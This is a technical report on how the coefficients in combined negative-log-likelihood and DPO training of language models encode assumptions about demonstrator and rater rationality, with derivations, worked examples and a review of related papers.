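# What the loss weights in combined supervised and preference training assume about human rationality

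## The two losses, their coefficients and the models of human choice behind them

A language model that has only been pre-trained, meaning trained to predict a large body of text, tends to continue a question rather than answer it. Developers train it further to turn it into an assistant, and much of that training uses two kinds of evidence about what people want. A demonstration is a response for the model to imitate, written by a person or taken from another model. A comparison is a rater's judgement that one of two responses to the same prompt is better. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, which uses demonstrations to teach the model to follow instructions, followed by preference fine-tuning, which uses comparisons to fit it to human judgements of what is better.

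Some developers train a model on supervised and preference data at once by adding two losses together. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model fits some data, and training adjusts the model to make it smaller. The sum needs two coefficients, a mixing weight $\alpha$ and a number $\beta$ inside the preference loss, and most practitioners adjust both until the model performs well. But each loss is also based on a statistical model of human choice, which includes a number for how reliably a person picks the better option. If that number carries over into the losses, then anyone who sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is also making a claim about how reliably people choose, perhaps without noticing.

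### One prompt, two losses

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, use the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a polite note with an apology, a reason and a promised new date. In the comparison, the rater prefers this note to a response that advises the student to say they were busy and professors have to deal with it. The polite note is therefore both the demonstration and the chosen response, meaning the one that won the comparison.

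Call the prompt $x$, the demonstration $y_D$, the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. The model in training, or policy, gives each response a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that the model produces one at a time). The supervised loss is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

$$L_{\text{NLL}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_D \mid x)$$

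A demonstration of 50 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a loss of about 11.2. Zeng and colleagues point out that minimising this loss over many demonstrations amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the demonstrators and the model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and is zero only when the two are identical. A model that reached the minimum would therefore give every response, weak or good, exactly as often as the demonstrators do.

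The preference loss comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced the method known as DPO. It needs a second, frozen model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually a copy of the policy as it stood before preference training. The quantity that matters is how much further the policy has moved towards the chosen response than towards the rejected one:

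$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, $h$ is zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. It falls as $h$ grows. The combined objective is then

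$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{NLL}}$$

Conventions differ on where the weight goes. The general objective in Zeng and colleagues has one "tuneable" weight on the demonstrations and another on the comparisons. Its DPO-style form, Regularized Preference Optimization, weights the preference term and leaves the weight on the NLL term at one. Only the ratio of the two weights affects where the minimum lies, so a preference weight of 4 in this form is equivalent to $\alpha = 0.25$ in the convention above.

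### A person who usually picks the better option

The standard model of a noisy chooser supposes that every option $c$ has a reward $r(c)$, a number for how good it is, which nobody observes directly. The person then chooses with probability

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(b\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(b\, r(c'))}$$

where the sum runs over all the options available. This is Boltzmann choice, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe the multiplier, here $b$, as a measure of how rational the human is. At $b = 0$ the person picks at random. As $b$ grows without limit, only the best option keeps any probability.

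One justification for this formula is noise in perception. Suppose the person sees each option's reward with a random error added and picks whatever looks best. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choices follow the formula exactly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) multiplies the reward by the rationality coefficient before adding the error, so the larger the coefficient, the less the error affects the choice. Jeon and colleagues instead assume that the person settles for an outcome that is good enough on average, and assume nothing further about how that person chooses. The more loss the person tolerates, the smaller the coefficient. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the same rule from axioms. The most important axiom is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the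 odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer.

These arguments make the formula a natural default, but they are not evidence that raters behave this way. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) states the main reservation, which is that the model treats every departure from reward as random noise and so cannot represent systematic bias. For example, no value of $b$ describes the error of a rater who always favours the longer response, because that error is consistent. The 2023 survey describes another noise model, in which the rater follows the formula 90% of the time and otherwise answers at random. This rater errs at least 5% of the time however obvious the right answer is, whereas the Boltzmann error rate approaches zero as the gap in reward widens.

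With only two options the formula simplifies. Divide the top and bottom by $\exp(b_C\, r(y_1))$, writing $b_C$ for the raters' coefficient, and the result is

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-b_C\,[r(y_1) - r(y_2)])} = \sigma\big(b_C\,[r(y_1) - r(y_2)]\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, with the rater's coefficient left visible.

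Demonstrators fit the same template with a longer menu. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice from everything the person could have done, which for a language model means every possible response to the prompt:

$$P(y_D) = \frac{\exp(b_D\, r(y_D))}{\sum_{y} \exp(b_D\, r(y))}$$

They also warn that nobody observes this menu. The modeller has to guess it, and a wrong guess distorts whatever reward the modeller infers.

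A small example shows how much the menu matters. Suppose the polite note has a reward of 2, a curt but civil note 1, and the dismissive advice 0. The demonstrator can also choose from another hundred useless responses, all with reward 0.

| Event | $b = 1$ | $b = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rater prefers the polite note to the curt one | 73% | 95% |
| Rater prefers the polite note to the dismissive one | 88% | 99.8% |
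| Demonstrator writes the polite note, three responses possible | 67% | 95% |
| Demonstrator writes the polite note, 103 responses possible | 7% | 77% |

Adding the hundred responses doesn't change the rater's choices between the original notes, as the axiom requires, but at $b = 1$ it means the demonstrator rarely succeeds. A person with one fixed coefficient can therefore seem reliable when rating but not when writing, so raw success rates in the two tasks are a poor guide to whether $b_D$ and $b_C$ differ.

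Real demonstrators do not consider every possible string of gibberish, so a common repair gives the chooser a starting habit $\pi_0$, which makes the probability of a response proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\exp(b_D\, r(x,y))$. The habit gives fluent text a high starting probability and nonsense almost none. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* gives the matching version of the axiom, in which the log-odds between two options are the reward difference times the coefficient plus the log-odds under the habit. Under that version, a rater comparing two responses would also lean towards the more usual one. Zeng and colleagues show that this reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model only if the habit is uniform. Combining Bradley–Terry raters with demonstrators who have a habit therefore assumes that the two groups differ, even before the coefficients are chosen.

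### How DPO follows, and where the rater's coefficient goes

DPO begins with an objective that Rafailov and colleagues took over from earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. The policy should earn high reward without straying far from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \tau\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL coefficient $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The paper calls this coefficient $\beta$, but this report uses a separate letter to distinguish two things that the paper's notation merges.

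The second step solves this exactly. Write out the KL term as an average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and collect everything inside one logarithm. The objective becomes $-\tau\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \tau \log Z(x)$, where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\tau}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never below zero, the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself. This is Boltzmann choice again, with the reference policy as the habit and $1/\tau$ as the coefficient.

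Third, take logarithms and rearrange, so that the reward appears in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x)$$

The constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, far too many to compute. The last step gets rid of it. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term in $Z(x)$ cancels on substitution:

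$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\!\left(b_C\,\tau\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, take minus the logarithm, and the DPO loss appears, with $\beta = b_C\,\tau$.

In the original paper, $\beta$ equals $\tau$ because Rafailov and colleagues write the Bradley–Terry model with $\exp(r)$ and no multiplier, which sets $b_C$ to one without comment. This follows custom, as the 2023 survey notes that the usual form of the model assumes a coefficient of 1. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, restores the missing factor, so that DPO's $\beta$ is the KL coefficient divided by the scale of the annotators' noise. The conventional version sets that scale to one. His formula agrees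 with the one above because a noise scale is the reciprocal of a rationality coefficient.

We can calculate the product's effect from the equations above. Suppose raters favour one response in a pair 73% of the time, which means $b_C$ times the reward difference is 1. The optimal policy then multiplies the reference's odds between the two responses by $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is about 22,000 at the default setting in Rafailov and colleagues, $\beta = 0.1$, and 7.4 at the 0.5 they used for summarising Reddit posts. A modest majority among raters can thus become a near-certainty in the model, depending on $\beta$.

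All this describes the ideal optimum $\pi^*$, and the link to the KL-regularised objective weakens when a freely trained policy replaces it. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case with three responses, in which the reference policy gives the first two a probability of one half each and the third zero. When trained only on the judgement that the first response beats the second, DPO can reach its minimum while moving probability onto the third, which no rater has seen. The KL-regularised objective rules this out. The original proof excludes this case because it assumes that the reference policy gives every response some probability, but responses with tiny probability and no data are common in language.

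### Why one kind of feedback cannot reveal the coefficient

With comparisons alone, setting $b_C$ to one makes no claim about raters, because reward has no natural unit. Multiplying every reward by 3 and dividing the coefficient by 3 leaves their product unchanged. In the example of the three notes, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with $b = 3$ predict the same behaviour as rewards of 6, 3 and 0 with $b = 1$. The second description is of a less rational person who cares more about the outcome. More choices would make the estimate of the product more precise, but no number of them could separate the coefficient from the rewards.

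Several literatures make the same point. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* concludes that a claim about the right coefficient is meaningless unless the scale of reward is fixed. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) finds the same ambiguity when inferring players' rewards from how they play a game, and adds that assuming the wrong coefficient biases the scale of the inferred rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves how much of the reward a Boltzmann-rational policy determines, but the theorem takes the coefficient as given. Rafailov and colleagues prove a second, milder ambiguity, which is that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the raters' predicted choices nor the optimal policy.

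One remedy is to impose a unit. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) models reward as a weighted mixture of components and requires the weights to sum to one. Choices over sufficiently varied options then determine the weights and the noise level separately, though the noise level is expressed in a unit that the modeller chose. The 2023 survey mentions another remedy, a calibration reward, which is a set of cases whose true reward is already known. Such cases are hard to obtain for open-ended writing.

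Some quantities don't depend on the unit of reward. Suppose we multiply reward by $k$, divide $b_C$ and $b_D$ by $k$, and multiply $\tau$ by $k$ to preserve the relative weight of the KL penalty. The optimal policy stays the same because it depends on $r/\tau$. So do $\beta = b_C\,\tau$ and the rationality ratio $b_C/b_D$, which measures how sensitive raters are to reward differences relative to demonstrators. A modeller can choose the unit to make either $b_C$ or $b_D$ equal to one, but can't make both equal to one unless the two groups are equally sensitive. When demonstrations and comparisons depend on the same reward, the ratio is therefore a property of the people involved that no choice of unit can remove.

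### Facts about people, or settings?

Rafailov and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5 in a task where a classifier supplied the preferences, and described it as a control on how conservative the policy is. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also sweeps $\beta$ and compares the resulting models by their ratings. Kruzhilov found that $\beta$ also behaves like a step size, because it multiplies the gradient, which determines how far each training step moves the policy. He used plain gradient descent on a single preference dataset, so the raters' judgements were the same in every run. The policy ended furthest from the reference at $\beta = 0.002$, nearer to it at 0.01, and barely moved at the smallest value he tried.

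*SP^2DPO* (2026) derives $\beta$ as a KL coefficient in the usual way but then gives each comparison its own value, based partly on how reliable the preference signal is. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* explicitly treats the coefficient in the comparison model as a property of human judgement, and adjusts it to give less weight to judgements expected to be less faithful. The mixing weight $\alpha$ does not come from the derivation of DPO and enters only when someone adds the second loss. If the sum of the two losses can be interpreted as a single model of demonstrators and raters acting on one reward, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together describe how reliable the two groups are. Otherwise, they are only settings of the training procedure.

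## The case for reading the coefficients as a rationality ratio

If two losses are each the negative log-probability of some data, their sum measures how well one model fits both datasets, because the probabilities of independent observations multiply and so their logarithms add. The case for reading $\beta$ as a fact about people is that the combined objective has this form, with a model in which demonstrators and raters act on the same reward.

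### Each kind of feedback has its own coefficient

Jeon and colleagues provide the general model, which they call reward-rational choice. Besides demonstrations and comparisons, it covers other things that people do around robots, such as nudging an arm onto a better path, giving an instruction or switching the machine off. Each is evidence about the same underlying reward. If the observations are independent once we fix the reward, and if the options are themselves responses, the probability of $n$ observations is

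$$P(c_1, \ldots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(b_i\, r(c_i))}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} \exp(b_i\, r(c))}$$

where $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the menu for observation $i$. Every observation has its own coefficient $b_i$, and nothing in the model makes these coefficients equal. There's no obvious reason why they should be equal, since writing a good email and picking the better of two emails are different tasks.

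A developer can choose the unit of reward so that one coefficient equals one, but that does not determine the other. Combining demonstrations with comparisons in this model therefore requires assuming a ratio between the two coefficients. Leaving both out of the formulas assumes that the ratio is one.

The ratio stops mattering only if everyone is perfectly rational. Each choice then becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option has at least as much reward as every alternative. Jeon and colleagues use this approximation in a case study that combines three kinds of feedback, so they do not have to pick coefficients there. The approximation is hard to use with ordinary preference data because raters contradict one another. If one rater prefers the polite note and another prefers the curt one, both constraints hold only if the two notes have equal reward.

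The coefficients also affect which feedback is worth collecting. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that asks for whichever kind of feedback it expects to learn the most from. It calculates this using the probability of each possible answer, which depends on $b_i$. In their test environments, demonstrations were the best choice early on, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. Language models are usually trained in the same order, but the result depends on the coefficients the modeller gives to the two kinds of feedback.

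### Deriving the ratio from the losses

We can now extend the derivation of DPO to include demonstrators. The derivation is new here: a limited search of the literature found no paper that explicitly states the resulting ratio for language-model losses. It starts from three assumptions, about the demonstrators, the raters and the trained policy:

$$\pi_D(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(b_D\, r(x,y))$$

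$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(b_C\,[r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)]\big)$$

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\tau)$$

The same reward $r$ appears in all three. Demonstrators and the trained policy also start from the same reference policy and differ only in how strongly they respond to reward.

Solving the last formula for the reward gives $r = \tau \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Putting this into the raters' formula gives DPO's loss with $\beta = b_C\,\tau$, as before. Putting it into the demonstrators' formula gives

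$$\pi_D(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{b_D \tau} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}\; \pi^*(y \mid x)^{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = b_D\,\tau$$

The number $\lambda$ is the demonstrator exponent, the power to which we must raise the trained policy to describe the demonstrators. Dividing one product by the other removes $\tau$:

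$$\frac{\beta}{\lambda} = \frac{b_C\,\tau}{b_D\,\tau} = \frac{b_C}{b_D}$$

The KL coefficient is a design choice and tells us nothing about people, so it matters that it cancels.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and the trained policy makes the better one nine times as likely as the other. Demonstrators with $\lambda = 0$ choose evenly, like the reference policy. At $\lambda = 1/2$ they choose the better response by 3 to 1, or 75% of the time, and at $\lambda = 1$ by 9 to 1, like the trained policy. At $\lambda = 2$ they choose it by 81 to 1, which makes them more reliable than the policy trained on their demonstrations.

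The next step is to see which $\lambda$ the supervised loss assumes. Writing $\pi_\theta$ for the policy in training, minus the log-probability of a demonstration under the model above is

$$-\log \pi_D(y_D \mid x) = -\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_D \mid x) - (1-\lambda)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_D \mid x) + \log Z_\lambda(x)$$

$$Z_\lambda(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\lambda}$$

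At $\lambda = 1$ the middle term vanishes, because $Z_1$ is the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is one, and its logarithm is zero. This leaves $-\log \pi_\theta(y_D \mid x)$, the ordinary NLL loss. At other values of $\lambda$ between zero and infinity, the correct loss contains a sum over all possible responses that changes as the policy changes. The ordinary NLL loss is therefore correct only for demonstrators who behave exactly like the trained policy. The mixing weight $\alpha$ scales this loss but leaves $\lambda$ at one.

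With $\lambda$ fixed at one, $\beta$ is the rationality ratio. Someone who adds a plain NLL loss to a DPO loss with $\beta = 0.1$ is fitting a model in which raters are one tenth as sensitive to reward as demonstrators.

We can calculate what $\beta$ implies for behaviour. Take two responses, and let $L$ be the demonstrators' odds between them divided by the reference policy's odds. In the model, $L = \exp(b_D\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward difference, and the raters' odds are $\exp(b_C\,\Delta r)$, which equals $L^\beta$. Suppose the demonstrators' odds of choosing the polite note over the curt one are ten times the reference policy's, so $L = 10$. Raters should then prefer the polite note 91% of the time if $\beta = 1$, 76% if $\beta = 0.5$, and 56% if $\beta = 0.1$.

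The calculation also works in the other direction. In the earlier example, with 73% of raters agreeing and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy shifted the reference's odds by a factor of about 22,000. Since $\lambda = 1$ makes the demonstrators and the optimal policy identical, the demonstrators must have shifted the odds just as far. The factor describes only the model when a developer uses DPO alone, but adding the NLL loss makes it describe the demonstrators too.

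### Support in existing work, and a condition on the reference policy

Papers on DPO measure reward in different units, but the ratio of the raters' coefficient to the demonstrators' is the same. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published reports reward as $\beta$ times the log-probability ratio. In that unit, raters have a coefficient of one, and demonstrators with $\lambda = 1$ have a coefficient of $1/\beta$. *SP^2DPO* defines reward as the log-probability ratio alone, which gives raters a coefficient of $\beta$ and the same demonstrators a coefficient of one. In both units, raters are $\beta$ times as sensitive to reward as these demonstrators.

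The term "rationality coefficient" also appears in the literature on language models, though only for raters. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) uses it for a number $\gamma$ that converts the quality difference $m$ between two responses into a target probability $\sigma(\gamma m)$ that the better one wins. If a DPO policy fits these targets perfectly, $\beta h = \gamma m$, with $h$ as in the DPO loss. If we treat $m$ as the reward difference, the policy has $\tau = \beta/\gamma$. Then $\beta = \gamma\tau$, which is the relation $\beta = b_C\,\tau$ with $\gamma$ as $b_C$. We can interpret $\gamma$ by itself because the quality scores supply a unit of reward. But the method has no demonstrators to compare the raters with, so it gives no rationality ratio.

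Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, offer indirect support for setting $\lambda$ to one. They show that finding a policy that matches the experts' behaviour while staying close to the reference is equivalent to finding a reward for which the policy is optimal. If they measure the mismatch by total variation, a distance between two distributions, the objective reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The implied reward has the same form as DPO's, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus terms that do not affect comparisons between responses. On this account, supervised training fits the reward's optimal policy directly to the demonstrations, as $\lambda = 1$ requires, though Wang and colleagues don't draw that conclusion.

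They also point out that the reference policy contributes nothing to the gradient of the supervised loss. The likelihood above gives the same result, because the exponent on the reference policy is zero at $\lambda = 1$. A technical weakness of their argument is that they treat the convex conjugate associated with total variation as if it always returned its input. With the usual definition, this holds only for inputs between $-1/2$ and $1/2$, and the implied reward of a long response can fall outside that range. The argument is also about matching distributions and contains no model of a person making errors. It supports the claim that the two losses share a reward more strongly than the claim that $\beta$ measures human reliability.

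The reading also requires the reference policy to represent what people would write before reward influences them. A pre-trained model might be a reasonable stand-in, but developers often use a model that has already undergone supervised fine-tuning, sometimes on the same demonstrations they then use in the NLL loss. If that first round of training succeeded, the reference policy matches the demonstrators, and their formula then requires $b_D\,r$ to be constant across responses. Either $\lambda$ is zero, which contradicts the plain NLL loss, or every response has the same reward, which gives raters no reason to prefer one over another. The interpretation is coherent only if the demonstrations contain something the reference policy has not yet learned.

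### Joint training as a model of two groups

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, come closest to building the combined loss from a model of human choice. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback or AIHF, fits one reward to both datasets. Writing their temperature as $\tau$, the problem is

$$\max_{r}\; w_1\, \mathbb{E}[\log \pi_r(y_D \mid x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log P_r(y_w \text{ beats } y_l)]$$

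where $\pi_r$ is the policy that earns the most reward after paying the KL penalty $\tau$. Training alternates between two steps. One improves the policy under the current reward, and the other adjusts the reward to fit the demonstrations and comparisons better. Li and colleagues describe $w_1$, which corresponds to $\alpha$ here, as reflecting the relative sizes of the two datasets, and they try several values of it.

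Since $\pi_r$ is proportional to the reference policy times $\exp(r/\tau)$, demonstrators have a coefficient of $1/\tau$. For the raters, Li and colleagues say they want "internal model consistency". They start with a person who chooses among all responses by the demonstrators' formula, then remove every response except the two being compared. By the independence of irrelevant alternatives, raters should then also have a coefficient of $1/\tau$, so the rationality ratio is one.

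But the factor $1/\tau$ disappears when the paper writes out the likelihood. In the December 2024 version, the first line of the raters' likelihood uses the choice probabilities just described, but the next line replaces $\exp(r/\tau)$ with $\exp(r)$. For a uniform habit, the likelihood simplifies to $\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, which the paper equates with an earlier formula that includes $1/\tau$. The algorithm's update rule also omits the factor. As written, then, raters have a coefficient of one and demonstrators have $1/\tau$, so the ratio is $\tau$. The likelihoods with and without the factor agree only when $\tau$ is one.

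This may well be a slip. With comparisons alone it would be harmless, because we could absorb $\tau$ into the unit of reward. But in a joint objective the same reward also appears in the demonstrators' formula, so rescaling it changes how reliable we assume the demonstrators are.

Full consistency would also change DPO's loss. If raters share the demonstrators' coefficient but have a uniform habit, the derivation gives the DPO loss with $\beta = 1$. If they also share the demonstrators' habit, the probability that $y_w$ wins is $\pi^*(y_w)/(\pi^*(y_w) + \pi^*(y_l))$, and both $\beta$ and the reference policy drop out. The DPO-type version of AIHF that Li and colleagues present instead adds a plain NLL loss to a DPO loss with an adjustable $\beta$, so it allows raters and demonstrators to differ.

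A 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues, which has several of the same authors, reaches the same arrangement from two different accounts of noise. Raters have Gumbel errors of a fixed, standard size, so their coefficient is one. Demonstrators maximise reward minus a cost for departing from a default policy, which could reflect a limited capacity to process information or an aversion to ambiguity. The size of that cost is $\tau$, so their coefficient is $1/\tau$. The tutorial's joint objective keeps both choices.

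| Formulation | Demonstrators' coefficient | Raters' coefficient | Rationality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues, general model | $b_D$ | $b_C$ | any value |
| Li and colleagues, consistency argument | $1/\tau$ | $1/\tau$ | 1 |
| Li and colleagues, likelihood as written out | $1/\tau$ | 1 | $\tau$ |
| Zeng and colleagues, joint objective | $1/\tau$ | 1 | $\tau$ |

The tutorial also drops the factor $1/\tau$ when it derives the raters' model from the demonstrators' by restricting the choice to two responses. Zeng and colleagues present $\tau$ as a regularisation coefficient and make no claim about how raters compare with demonstrators. But if both models of choice and the shared reward are correct, their equations imply that the rationality ratio is $\tau$.

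Another version of AIHF, based on self-play, avoids the ratio by turning demonstrations into comparisons. The model generates its own response to each prompt, and the loss treats the demonstrator as a rater who chose the demonstration over that response, with the same $\beta$ that applies to real comparisons. This removes the need for $\lambda$, but it relies on comparisons that no person made.

These versions score almost the same on benchmarks. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and averaged its scores on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Full AIHF scored 64.8%, the self-play version 64.5% and the DPO-type version 64.3%, compared with 63.2% for DPO alone. These results favour using both kinds of data, but the experiment did not test which ratio best describes the people involved. The data also came largely from other models. Zeng and colleagues report that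 GPT-4 supplied the preference labels in UltraFeedback, and that OpenAI's Turbo models generated the UltraChat conversations used as demonstrations. Any ratio fitted to these datasets would therefore compare one language model's judgement with another's writing.

### Adding two rewards or fitting one

Li and colleagues also analyse a simple case with one prompt and a fixed list of possible responses, each with its own adjustable reward. The case shows an assumption that joint training makes and sequential training does not. They keep $1/\tau$ for both groups, so the rationality ratio is one.

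In sequential training, the supervised stage reproduces the frequencies in the demonstrations. These frequencies imply a reward $R_D$, such that the policy is proportional to $\exp(R_D/\tau)$. Next, the comparisons give a separate estimate of the reward, $R_P$. The last stage maximises $R_P$ while penalising departures from the supervised model, which multiplies that model's probabilities by $\exp(R_P/\tau)$. The final policy is therefore

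$$\pi_{\text{sequential}}(y) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{R_D(y) + R_P(y)}{\tau}\right)$$

This policy is the softmax, or Boltzmann choice, of the sum of two separately learned rewards. If both groups acted on the same reward and there were unlimited data, $R_D$ and $R_P$ would be equal up to a constant, and the policy would be the softmax of twice that reward. If demonstrators chose one response over another by 3 to 1, the policy would choose it by 9 to 1.

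This is a fault if the aim is to estimate how people choose, but a developer may want a model that beats its demonstrators. Zeng and colleagues give this as part of the reason models trained on preferences tend to do better than models trained only to imitate.

Sequential training also works with any rationality ratio. Suppose the coefficients differ, and we start from a uniform habit and fit the comparisons with the usual coefficient of one. Then the supervised model is proportional to $\exp(b_D\,r)$, the fitted reward is $b_C\,r$, and the final policy is proportional to $\exp\big((b_D + b_C/\tau)\,r\big)$. Greater reliability in either group makes the policy sharper, but the developer never has to assume how the groups compare, because each stage estimates reward in its own unit.

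Joint training does need that assumption, because it fits one reward to everything. With only two responses and a ratio of one, the result is simple. If there are $N_D$ demonstrations and $N_C$ comparisons, the joint policy gives the first response the probability

$$\pi_{\text{joint}} = \frac{N_D}{N_D + N_C}\,\pi_{\text{demonstrations}} + \frac{N_C}{N_D + N_C}\,\pi_{\text{comparisons}}$$

Li and colleagues give an example in which two responses are equally good. A hundred demonstrations split evenly between them, but ten comparisons split 6 to 4. Sequential training ends with a 60% probability for the first response, because the evenly split demonstrations do nothing to offset the noisy comparisons. Joint training pools all 110 observations and gives 56/110, or 51%. Both results stay the same if ten demonstrations split 6 to 4 and a hundred comparisons split evenly. Pooling $N_D$ demonstrations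 and $N_C$ comparisons also reduces the variance of the estimate to that from $N_D + N_C$ tosses of one coin.

The paper presents a similar weighted average for any number of responses, but it is exact only for two. The weights contain a factor $1/(\pi_i + \pi_j)$ for each pair of responses. The joint fit evaluates this factor at the joint policy, while the estimate from comparisons alone evaluates it at a different policy. With two responses, the probabilities sum to one, so the factor is one under both policies.

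With three responses, joint training can produce a policy that does not lie between the policies fitted to each dataset alone. Suppose 98 demonstrations split 56, 28 and 14 between responses A, B and C, and raters compare each pair 45 times. A beats B 15 times, B beats C 15 times, and A beats C 9 times. The demonstrations alone give B a probability of 28.6%, and so do the comparisons alone, which imply odds of 1 to 2 to 4. Any average of the two would also be 28.6%, but the joint fit gives B 31.0%. B gains because the two datasets rank A and C in opposite orders, and the joint fit is a compromise in which neither is far ahead of B. Joint training still balances the two sources, but it does so by trading off the fit to each dataset, not by averaging the two policies.

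The larger assumption is that a demonstration and a comparison are tosses of the same coin. This requires $b_D = b_C$ and demonstrators with no habit that favours either response. Suppose the ratio is 0.1, so that demonstrators choose the better of two responses 91% of the time and raters choose it 56% of the time. With equal numbers of demonstrations and comparisons, the pooled estimate settles at 73%, which matches neither group's rate, and more data does not correct it. A joint likelihood with the correct ratio would fit both groups with a single reward.

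## The case that the coefficients are regularisers and stabilisers

Some developers add an NLL loss to DPO because DPO alone can make the chosen response less probable. Others add it as a precaution, to keep the policy from drifting towards responses that no rater has judged. Developers seldom describe the loss as half of a joint likelihood. Neither reason for adding it requires a model of how demonstrators choose, and under both, $\alpha$ is a setting that developers may adjust until training works.

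### How the chosen response loses probability

DPO's loss depends only on $h$, the policy's relative shift towards the chosen response. Suppose the reference policy gives the polite note a log-probability of −40 and the curt note −42, and training lowers them to −50 and −72. Then $h$ is 20, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the policy has become about 22,000 times less likely to write the polite note. The loss would be the same if the two log-probabilities had moved to −30 and −52 instead.

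So the loss permits a fall, but something else has to cause it. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, look for the cause in the gradient. Write $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the policy's probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Differentiating the DPO loss with respect to each gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{DPO}}/\partial p_l}{\partial L_{\text{DPO}}/\partial p_w} = -\frac{p_w}{p_l}$$

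If the chosen response is 100 times as probable as the rejected one, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected response's probability as to an equal change in the chosen one's. As $p_l$ approaches zero with $\beta$ below one, the slope of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability grows without limit, while the slope for the chosen response approaches zero. Training then does little except suppress the rejected response. Since the two responses answer the same prompt with many of the same words and patterns, suppressing one tends to lower the other's probability too. The lost probability goes to responses outside the data.

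Yan and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four prompts and ten responses, two of which appeared in no comparison. The chosen responses gained probability at first, then lost it as the two unseen responses gained.

The gradient argument is weaker than it looks, because the asymmetry depends on measuring change in probabilities. If we measure it in log-probabilities, the slopes are equal and opposite:

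$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \log p_w} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \log p_l} = +\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$$

In an appendix, Yan and colleagues similarly concede that the gradients for single tokens are of the same scale for both responses, but they maintain that the effect still matters over whole sequences. I find their explanation more convincing where it relies on the overlap between the two responses and on the fact that DPO's loss doesn't change when both log-probabilities fall by the same amount.

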